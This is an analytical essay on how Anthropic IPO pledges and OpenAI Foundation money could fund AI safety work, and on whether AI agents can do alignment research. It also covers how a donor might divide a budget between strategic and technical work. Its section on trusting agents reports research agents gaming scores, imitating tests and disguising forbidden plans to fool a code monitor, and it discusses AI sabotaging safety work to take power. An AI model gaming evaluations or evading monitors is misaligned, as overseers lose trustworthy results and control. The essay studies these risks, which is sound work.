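The match is the firmest of the four promises. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that employees made before 30 September. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company also showed prospective investors a non-cash expense for this giving. But if an employee keeps the shares, charities lose both the shares and the match.

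The founders' pledge does not appear to be legally binding. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend to give little at first because they are busy. He still expected Anthropic's founders to keep their promise eventually, since they could hardly find another use for so much money.

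Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund outright. Its seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They therefore have a great deal of influence over the two largest sums.

KSL reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some money is available sooner, because the founders sold part of their holdings in the listing and the company let staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in an earlier round that began in February. Other gifts may take years to reach a charity, because some employees will probably use donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but let them choose the recipients later.

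None of the four promises reserves a share for AI safety. Employees and institutions told TechCrunch that the money would probably go to AI safety research and groups connected with effective altruism, but effective altruists also support global health and animal welfare. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes how animal charities have been courting AI employees too. The US Treasury secretary said that at least one founder would soon donate to a government savings scheme for children.

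### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, owns about a quarter of the company, a stake worth roughly $220 billion in spring 2026. In October 2025, the foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for work that helps society cope with the risks of AI. It has said only that it will spend this money "in the years ahead".

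Taylor (2026), who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's board, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. This includes early spending from the $25 billion, and covers life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. The planned total is more than 130 times the $7.6 million in grants that the non-profit made in 2024, a figure reported in The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*.

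The AI resilience programme covers model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba reports in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but he does not break the total down by area. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, which is 3% of the $1 billion but more than a quarter of what donors spent on AI safety in 2022. The real amount could be much higher or lower.

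Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, writes that the company's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment. He still considers alignment critical but now sees it as only one part of the problem. Model safety may therefore remain a modest share of the Foundation's spending, even if the total grows quickly.

### How many years of hiring the money would cover

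Suppose Anthropic's founders keep their promise and 5% of the money goes to AI safety. That would be $5.6 billion, or 48 times what donors gave to the field in 2022. Suppose also that existing donors go on paying for the roughly 1,100 people who worked in the field in 2025, so that the new money pays only for additional staff. If the field starts with N people and grows by a fraction g each year, and each person costs c a year, the new money spent after n years is

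S = c · N · [((1 + g)^1 − 1) + ((1 + g)^2 − 1) + … + ((1 + g)^n − 1)]

Kidd reported that the number of researchers grew by about 25% a year. Hobbhahn's upper figure for funding a new group was $300,000 per person. With these numbers, the money pays for 275 extra people in the first year, costing $83 million, and 619 in the second, costing $186 million. It runs out after about eight years, when the field has about 6,600 people.

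| Share of the founders' pledge | Amount | Years to spend it at 25% growth | Years to spend it at 50% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.1 billion | 4 | 3 |
| 5% | $5.6 billion | 8 | 5 |
| 20% | $22.4 billion | 13 | 8 |

Higher salaries would not change the answer much. At $600,000 per person and 25% growth, the $5.6 billion would still last about six years. Investment returns would make it last longer, while large purchases of computing power could use it up much sooner.

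Most of the spending comes late, because a field that grows by a constant percentage adds few people at first. In the example, the field spends about $580 million in the first three years, a tenth of the total. A donor who expects transformative AI within three years could not spend most of the money in time if hiring continued at the recent rate. They would need to find work that grows faster, or to have helped organisations expand earlier.

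### Giving before the wave

In December 2025, when the listing was still uncertain, Jeff Kaufman, who directs a detection programme at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, concluded from this that if other donors are about to give much more, an earlier donation is worth more than a later one.

In his example, a charity will receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year, and another donor has $200,000 to give. If the donor gives it all now, the charity has $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If the donor gives half each year, the charity has $1.1 million this year and $10.1 million next year. The $100,000 that differs between the two plans would raise this year's budget by 9% or next year's by 1%.

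Kaufman had also learned from running a programme that expansion takes time. A grant this year can pay for the managers who will supervise next year's recruits.

Small donors gain by hurrying only if big funders have not already moved enough of their own spending forward. Funders who did this perfectly would keep going until an extra dollar did as much good in one year as in any other, but they would have to predict the listing and be able to spend faster. Berger's admission that Open Philanthropy spent too slowly in 2024 suggests that it could not move nearly enough money forward.

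The more serious danger is that the money may not come, or may come and then stop. One participant in a 2026 discussion recalled that after FTX collapsed, more people were competing for the remaining money because many had quit other jobs to start AI safety work. An Anthropic employee replied that organisations should prepare for a listing but not count on it, and should be cautious about career decisions that would be hard to reverse.

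The listing has since happened, but the advice still applies to donations, which could be smaller or later than charities hope. Kaufman told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of honestly earned shares, even if the AI industry collapsed. The founders' pledge could lose 90% of its value and still be worth $11 billion. The timing is less certain than the total, so a charity that hires before the money arrives needs enough savings to survive a delay of a year or two.

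Kaufman's argument also still applies. Many employees cannot give most of their shares before spring 2027, so a donor who gives during the winter will still be ahead of them.

### Preparing to spend it

Critics who doubt the field is ready point to how few people choose its grants. One estimate from early 2026 was that 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's technical team had only three grant investigators in late 2025.

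The best evidence that funders can fix this comes from the same team, which tripled its staff in a year and increased its yearly grants from about $40 million to over $140 million. One of the organisation's grantmakers thought each dollar did about as much good as before. If so, the good done grew almost in proportion to the money, but the grantmaker was judging their own organisation's work, and it is too early to see what the newer grants achieve. Before it grew, the team had also been turning away or delaying good projects, so the next tripling may be harder.

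Coefficient is also expanding in other causes. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work. Berger said that month that Coefficient might grow a lot to spend faster, but did not expect it to dominate. Coefficient now has separate funds for its main causes, open to outside donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project also advise large donors on AI safety.

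New funders may still hire staff away from older ones. Jacob Trefethen, who oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient, left to run the OpenAI Foundation's work on diseases. His departure did not directly affect AI safety grants, but competition for experienced people could easily affect them too.

Charities with simpler tasks have also needed time to prepare. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households, which may be the easiest kind of charity to expand. But recipients need mobile phones to receive the money, so it offers phones for about $15 to people who don't have one. KSL reports that GiveDirectly has spent months looking for barriers to rapid growth and has secured investment in a supply chain for many more phones. An AI safety group is more likely to be short of research managers, and finding them takes much longer than getting phones.

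Cameron Meyer Shorb runs Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on animal welfare. He has met a couple of Anthropic employees, but thinks his relationships with the advisers who help donors plan may matter more. He also says effective altruists have learned not to depend too much on one funder. But if many new donors follow the same few advisers, charities could have hundreds of donors and still lose most of their income when one adviser changes its mind.

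### Donors with a stake in an AI company

Some of the organisations that could receive this money are supposed to check Anthropic's work. Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026 to recommend that large AI developers have independent bodies review their safety claims. According to Transformer, the policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He acknowledged that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations to potential reviewers.

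A reviewer that depended on those donations would have a reason to avoid upsetting the donors. Its income would also tend to rise and fall with Anthropic's share price, even if it owned no shares. One critic warned that the public might come to see such groups as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders.

Anthropic's donors could also influence the field without putting pressure on anyone. Most people who work at Anthropic presumably think it is better to build advanced AI carefully than to leave it to others, and can sincerely prefer charities that share this view. Transformer expects groups that test models, study alignment or design practical rules to do well, and groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt development, to receive little. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient, Transformer's main funder, of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her group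 for that reason.

Karnofsky has argued for measures that let companies reduce risk without slowing down. Companies are presumably more likely to adopt these than measures that would make them lose their lead. His critics see his argument as motivated reasoning because he works at an AI company. The argument could be right whatever his motives, but if every large donor accepts it, few people will be working on what to do if it is wrong.

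Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and critic of effective altruism, takes a more favourable view of the donors. He trusts Anthropic's employees to keep most of their promises, and would be very enthusiastic if they spent money on improving their own industry, which they understand better than almost any other cause. But he thinks the whole industry needs some form of accountability, and that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks.

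Some organisations have rules to limit the conflict. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and has turned down other donations to protect its independence. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer asked in early 2026, MIRI, FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees. Coefficient's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally.

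If more reviewers adopt METR's rules, they won't be able to use much of the new money. Donors without ties to an AI company could then do more good by supporting these reviewers than by adding to research that Anthropic's employees already want to fund.

### Advocacy instead of research

Another proposal is for individual donors to stop funding AI safety research and fund political advocacy instead. One writer argued in 2026 that research charities had plenty of money while groups that lobby for AI laws were very short of it.

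American tax law partly explains the gap. Donors can deduct gifts to ordinary charities, which can do only limited lobbying, but not gifts to advocacy groups, which can lobby freely. Good Ventures, the private foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz fund Coefficient, cannot pay for election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political donations from its Public Benefit Fund, and much of the equity its employees have pledged is reportedly meant for ordinary charities. An individual with cash not already committed to charity can therefore pay for political work that most of the new money cannot fund.

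One critic went further and predicted that donors connected with Anthropic would hire many technical researchers, whose work would reassure the public while companies raced ahead. The writer who wanted more money for advocacy agreed that the whole field should not adopt one company's plan, but thought alignment research was worth pursuing even if nobody could be sure alignment was possible.

By March 2026, Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, and its employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four such candidates. These donations weaken the claim that nobody in the industry will pay for advocacy, but they do not help groups that want to stop the development of superintelligence, which Anthropic is trying to build.

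The case for funding advocacy is strongest for donors giving cash before Anthropic's employees can sell most of their shares. After that, employees could also give some of the proceeds to political groups, but those gifts wouldn't qualify for the tax deduction or the company's match. With $1 million to give, an employee entitled to the three-for-one match could provide $1 million to a lobbying group or $4 million to a research charity.

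## Buying research with computing power

Donors who cannot hire researchers fast enough may find it easier to buy computing power. AI agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. If they can do safety research, a donor could rent a thousand of them for a month without having to find managers or offices.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced a plan of this kind in *Introducing Superalignment* in July 2023. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years.

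The team wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. It first needed a way to train AI on tasks that people find hard to judge, and hoped that other AI systems could help judge them. It would then automatically search the trained system for bad behaviour and internal signs of problems. Finally, the team would deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its methods caught them.

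OpenAI promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Six people familiar with the team doing the work said it never received close to that much (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). One of them said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for more between budgets. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1–2%, according to a brief summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

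The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 total would have been only 2.5% of the 2026 total.

In November 2023, Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever stopped doing work for the company. Kahn's sources said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its computing power, though one said it had been short of computing power from the beginning. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining staff. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. OpenAI did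 not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

This case shows that a safety team inside a company depends on the company's leaders for computing power as well as salaries, and that leaders can easily break a vague promise. We can't learn from it whether computing power can replace researchers, because the models of 2023 could not do research on their own and the team said it lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas.

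### Ten failures with a score

By 2026, agents could do some alignment research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues including Leike, reported that agents had outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. The Superalignment team had published experiments on a similar problem in December 2023.

A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten common faults in small AI models. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' mistakes, seeking power, and obeying disguised harmful requests. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

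For each fault, some agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, described it in a short paper, and wrote the code. A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score, and posted the result for the other four to read.

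The score came from three to five public tests for each fault. On each test, it measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the training had closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 60% to 90% would have closed 75% of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these figures. This mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so they couldn't do well by mastering a single test. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

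The agents' best methods improved the models on all ten faults, including on a test that the agents never saw. Most of the gains also persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored it. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the researchers, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

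An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours each cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours. The $960 doesn't include the cost of the chips the agents used for training.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents learned from every score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck, whereas the researchers had about four ideas per fault. The researchers may not have been the strongest in the field, and people at leading AI companies might have had more time and better reasons to try hard. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods,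 and people refine those methods.

Chen and colleagues also made a second comparison, which was fairer in one respect. They started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents in 30 others choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so the researchers' suggestions seem to have added little once agents could test and revise them. But both groups of agents had read the same survey of human research.

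Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much more capable model. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, and could change only the training examples. The best model it produced scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Because the agent had been working to raise this score, the result may overstate how well aligned the model was in other situations.

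### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also used Claude Opus 4.8, but gave it questions that no program could grade. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to describe and control the personas a language model adopts, and the other was how to detect when the data fed to a certain type of model has changed from what the model was built for. The agents could not look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results.

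For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. It reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a complete paper. People had to fix one software bug, but the agents did all the engineering the research itself required. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

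The authors rejected both papers. They gave the personas paper a 2 and the other paper a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches, but the agents had tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and given up on them too soon. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches, dropped all of them within 14 hours, and then argued that no method of this kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

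The agents also made poor use of criticism. The AI reviewers they had access to found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in up to 15 rounds of review, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

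Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the project's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The researchers repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw much the same failures, although this agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. They plan to test stronger models too.

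| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce ten known faults | Answer two open research questions |
| Judge | Automatic tests | The authors of the original papers |
| Attempts judged | About 150 per fault | One paper per question |
| Outcome | Agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults compared | Authors rejected both papers |

Since the same model succeeded in one experiment and failed in the other, the task probably explains most of the difference. This isn't certain, because the two teams also used different software and standards of success.

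### Why a score lets agents multiply

An automatic score lets a funder buy many attempts and keep the best one. Without one, somebody has to read every attempt, which may cost more than producing them.

Suppose a share p of attempts are good. A judge recognises every good one but also approves a share f of the bad ones. The chance that an approved attempt is really good is

p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

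With 1,000 attempts, of which 1% are good, the results depend heavily on the judge.

| Share of bad attempts approved | Good attempts approved | Bad attempts approved | Chance that an approved attempt is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 5% | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| 20% | 10 | 198 | 5% |

The formula does not include the number of attempts. With ten times as much computing power, the second judge would approve 100 good attempts and about 500 bad ones, and an expert checking one a day would need more than two years to get through them. More computing power speeds up research only if the judge is accurate or the funder can also pay for more expert checking.

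A score also lets agents build on one another's work. When Chen and colleagues stopped five agents from reading one another's results, the share of the gap the agents closed on one fault fell from 23% to 17%. The researchers ran each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance. But it suggests that agents can combine their efforts productively when they share a measure of success, even if, as Soares argues, the strongest human alignment researchers do not.

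AI could take over the judging, and a reliable AI reviewer could also help train better research agents. The AI reviewers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues found real faults, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A fair test would need some good papers too.

### Alignment theory and strategy

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which argues that this problem is especially dangerous in alignment. Developers will know if agents find no solution, but if agents produce a convincing solution with a serious hidden mistake, developers may release a dangerous system because they believe it is safe. This could happen even if no agent intends harm. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among a thousand agents may be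 little better evidence than one agent's answer.

Computers can check some kinds of mathematical proof in alignment theory, so agents might soon do much of that work. But a proof is useful only if its definitions describe real AI systems, and people still have to judge whether they do. Agents could have helped MIRI write the software for its 2017 programme faster without showing its leaders whether the theory was right.

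Another limit is that some research has to be done in sequence. Ajeya Cotra, who advised Open Philanthropy before she joined METR, points out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a deep theoretical problem may need three or four insights, each of which builds on the last. A hundred agents may find the first insight sooner, but none can start on the second until the first is found. Agents have an advantage over new recruits here, because a faster model can shorten each step of the reasoning.

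Strategic research has even fewer automatic tests. A program can score forecasts once events have happened and check whether a policy paper cites a law correctly, but it can't determine whether a plan for sharing power after superintelligence arrives is wise. Researchers also can't try such a plan many times to see how often it works.

Forethought's project to automate such research, which it calls "macrostrategy", aims to make more of it testable. Forethought wants rated examples, as well as tests that distinguish good reasoning from flattery or a reluctance to reach unpopular conclusions. Researchers have assembled one set of arguments rated by thoughtful people, but Forethought thinks training a model would take dozens of times more ratings. If the raters have poor judgement, an agent will learn to please them, just as applicants learn to please a funder.

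Agents can still help strategists with narrower tasks, such as summarising treaties, listing objections to a plan, or working out what a proposed rule would require. This help could save a good strategist a lot of time, but it is less useful to someone who can't tell which objections matter.

### Cotra's case for a critical period

In the same interview, Cotra thinks that once AI can do nearly all AI research, companies could go from systems that are not yet very dangerous to uncontrollable superintelligence in about a year. During that year, people would also have far more capable research labour than ever before. She wants companies and funders to shift as much of this labour as possible from building stronger AI to protection, with each generation of AI helping to make the next one safe. Protection includes alignment, defences against hacking and engineered diseases, and tools that help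 people make decisions together.

Cotra estimates that over 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid human salaries. She thinks that in a few years, most of that money might do more good if it paid for AI instead. To prepare, a funder should regularly test which of its grantees' tasks AI can do, and track its spending on AI separately from other grants. If AI turned out to be especially good at mathematics, the funder could support more mathematical alignment research.

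The plan assumes there will be a period of at least several months when AI is very useful but not yet out of control, and that people will recognise it. The plan would fail if AI went from modest ability to superintelligence in a few weeks, or if AI became excellent at improving AI while remaining poor at everything else. Cotra's answer to the second problem is that such AI could help train models with the missing skills. She would prefer the transition to take ten years or more, and sees her plan as a way to use whatever time there is.

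An outside funder might not be able to buy AI labour when it matters most. A company that was well ahead might keep its best model to itself, or charge a very high price because it wanted the chips for its own research. Cotra suggests that funders could own chips and rent them out until they were needed, or hold shares in firms such as Nvidia, whose value would rise with the price of computing. Funders with their own chips would still need a company's permission to run its best model on them.

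Funders would also have to make decisions much faster. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee's proposal might pass through two to four layers of managers, which Cotra thought would not suit a billion-dollar purchase of AI labour. Some work can't wait for the critical period. Stockpiling protective equipment and getting governments used to the idea of a treaty both take years, so she thinks people should start on them now.

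### Whether the agents can be trusted

An agent with harmful goals of its own would have a reason to do alignment research badly. Cotra thinks it would have the same reason to sabotage work on biodefence or better public reasoning, since both would make it harder for AI to take power.

She replies that developers can get useful work from agents they don't fully trust by monitoring them and checking what they produce. She is fairly optimistic about this for early systems. But people slow the work to human speed if they check everything, and they give the agents an opportunity to do harm if they check very little.

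The two experiments are only mildly reassuring about cheating. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents built training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the monitor would approve it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as their best came from these attempts. But they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and they could count only the cheating they detected. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating.

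A study on Anthropic's research blog found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. A funder who ran many agents together to get more safety research could therefore need more supervision per agent as well as more in total.

One way to limit the danger is to start with experimental work that people can check, and use it to improve the methods for checking everything else. For example, agents could plant errors in research papers and measure how often human and AI reviewers find them. Reviewers would then have an error rate to reduce, though the test would not prove that they can catch a mistake nobody has thought of.

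### The same speed-up for capability research

AI that speeds up safety research will probably also speed up research on making AI more capable. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models that already help build their successors can help alignment researchers just as much.

Even if AI can speed up safety research, people would be no better prepared for a dangerous system if AI development sped up equally. Suppose both become ten times as fast. Companies then make ten years' progress in one year, and safety researchers do ten years' work in the same year. If safety research becomes only five times as fast, safety researchers will have done half as much work when a dangerous system arrives as they would have done without AI.

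Chen and colleagues think alignment may well fall behind in this way. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took only about 30 minutes of training, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. They also worry about dangers too new or too rare to have a test. Companies can usually see much sooner whether a model has become better at writing code.

How companies divide their AI labour could matter more than the speed-up. Cotra fears that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent AI workers might assign only 100 of them to safety, which she considers the most likely way for the plan to fail. If the company assigned 10,000 instead, it would have 100 times as many safety workers and only about 10% fewer on capabilities. Even at a λ of 0.5, safety research would go ten times as fast.

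Competition would discourage a company from giving up even that 10%. Cotra doubts that a law could easily set the share, because regulators would have to decide which projects count as safety. An agreement between companies might break competition law. She would like companies to increase the share gradually as AI improves, and wants to know how much of their human and AI labour goes to safety. OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team shows that a company making such a commitment would have to specify what total the percentage applies to, how much the team receives each year, and who outside the company can check.

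## How to divide people and money between strategic and technical work

A donor with a fixed budget for AI risk should divide it between technical and strategic work so that the next dollar would do equal good in either. If the next dollar would do more good in technical work, the donor should move money there from strategic work until the two are equal.

### A budget of $300 million

Suppose one donor pays for all the work of both kinds and has $300 million this year. The value of the work is

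value = 2 · ln(T) + 1 · ln(S)

where T and S are the millions spent on technical and strategic work, and ln is the natural logarithm. Under this formula, every doubling of spending adds the same value, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The 2 means that doubling technical work is worth twice as much as doubling strategic work.

The next million adds about 2/T if it goes to technical work and 1/S if it goes to strategic work. These are equal when T is twice S, so the best split is $200 million for technical work and $100 million for strategic work.

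The best split depends on the formula and past spending as well as the weights. If the formula used square roots instead of logarithms, with the same weights, the best split would be $240 million for technical work and $60 million for strategic work. With logarithms, if technical work already had $250 million and strategic work $50 million, the next strategic dollar would do two and a half times as much good as the next technical one, even though technical work has the higher weight.

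Now suppose strategic work can absorb only $50 million this year. If the donor puts the spare $50 million into technical work, the gain is 2 · ln(250/200), or 0.45. If the donor saves it instead, the gain is 3 · ln(350/300), or 0.46, assuming that next year the limit disappears and the budget is again $300 million. The two gains are almost equal, so even a 10% chance that next year will be too late makes saving the worse choice.

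The donor could also pay to raise the limit, for example by training research managers. With $250 million in technical work and $50 million in strategic work, it is worth paying up to $1.50 to make room for one more strategic dollar, and more if the room lasts beyond this year. Real limits can be much tighter. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* set out a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time equivalents, or $5.1 million for about 16 if it expanded.

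### Why returns might be logarithmic

In essays published by FHI, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields with many different problems. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. Researchers who start with the cheapest will spend $10 million on the first ten solutions, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten, so each tenfold rise in spending brings the same benefit.

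The result doesn't depend much on the order in which researchers take the problems. Cotton-Barratt also worked out what happens if researchers know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. With 200 problems, each 5% harder than the last, doubling the total investment from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the return on the next unit by a factor of 1.9, close to the factor of 2 that logarithmic returns would give. With only 100 problems, the factor was about 1.4, because researchers were running out of problems to solve.

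If returns are logarithmic and spending grows by a constant percentage each year, progress should be linear over time. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher found this pattern in science in 1978 by comparing the number of first-rate discoveries with the resources spent on research. Annual approvals of new drugs in the United States have also not kept pace with spending, though Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the drug industry may have other difficulties. He fits Moore's law into the pattern by assuming that breakthroughs multiply one another's effects.

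Young fields may behave differently. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, and with the square root of the total in new ones. If both kinds of work on AI risk follow the square-root pattern, the split of $240 million and $60 million would be closer to correct. But the number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress.

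In some fields, a funder can estimate the weights from past results. In Cotton-Barratt's example, medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, so each 3% increase in total research adds about 0.6 months of healthy life. Nobody has such a measure for AI risk, so the weights have to come from judgement.

### Where the logarithm fails

Cotton-Barratt excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than the next, because progress there comes in jumps. Alignment could be such a field if a single idea would solve most of the problem.

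Some work is worth little until it is finished. An inspection scheme that covers 90% of the world's data centres may not stop a state from training a forbidden model in the other 10%. A donor who can afford only one of two such schemes should pay for one in full rather than half of each.

Thresholds have a similar effect. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, assume that the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve as the world becomes better prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A simple version is

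chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(P − 5)))

where P is the level of preparation. Going from 1 to 2 raises the chance from 2% to 5%, but going from 4.5 to 5.5 raises it from 38% to 62%. On the lower part of this curve, each step is worth more than the last, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. The best use of money then depends on whether a donor can reach the steep part.

### Paying for strategy first

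Strategic findings can also change which technical work is worth doing. The formula for the $300 million budget leaves out this effect because it adds the value of strategic work to the value of technical work.

Suppose there are two technical programmes and only one of them addresses the real danger. A donor with $300 million who can't tell which one it is might split the money evenly, so only $150 million would help. If the donor first spent $10 million on a strategic study, it could identify the right programme and leave $290 million to spend on it. Without the study, the donor would need $580 million to put as much into the right programme.

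A real study might give the wrong answer. If returns are logarithmic, the donor should divide the $290 million in proportion to how likely each programme is to be the right one.

| Chance that the study is right | Technical budget that would do equally well without it |
|---|---|
| 100% | $580 million |
| 90% | $419 million |
| 70% | $315 million |
| 60% | $296 million |

A perfectly accurate study is therefore worth $280 million of extra technical funding but costs only $10 million. A study with 60% accuracy isn't worth its cost. So the case for funding strategic work before technical work depends on finding people with very good judgement, which Flynn had already identified as a bottleneck, and on funders acting on what those people find.

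There is some evidence that funders and companies act on strategic research. Forethought claims on its *Donate* page that its research has fed into AI companies' plans, but this is an organisation's account of its own influence. Technical work can continue while the strategic question is unsettled, because experiments can show which dangers are real. A donor can pay for promising experiments now and hold back the largest commitments until that question is clearer.

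### Ord's argument about early and late work

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people understand distant dangers poorly. Someone could spend ten years on one approach to AI safety and then learn that another risk mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. So, other things being equal, an hour of work is worth more when the danger is close enough to understand clearly.

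Ord thought some kinds of work should still come early. It is better to correct a mistaken course before a field has spent years following it. People who learn a skill early can use it for longer, and an hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Research whose steps must be done in order also needs an early start, though he was least sure how much this mattered, because his examples from business involved delays of only a couple of years.

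Ord concluded that research on a specific danger might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. One reader replied that a movement needs real research to attract researchers, and that people learn things from doing research that they can't learn from planning. Ord had accepted part of this in his essay, where he supported some early research because of what it would teach the field and the people it would attract.

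Ord's advice relied on surveys in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI in 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. He recommended shifting toward direct work as that date approaches, so by his advice a donor who now expects such AI within a few years should give direct work a larger share. Broad strategic research also loses some of its value when there is less time left to act on its findings.

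### How fast to spend

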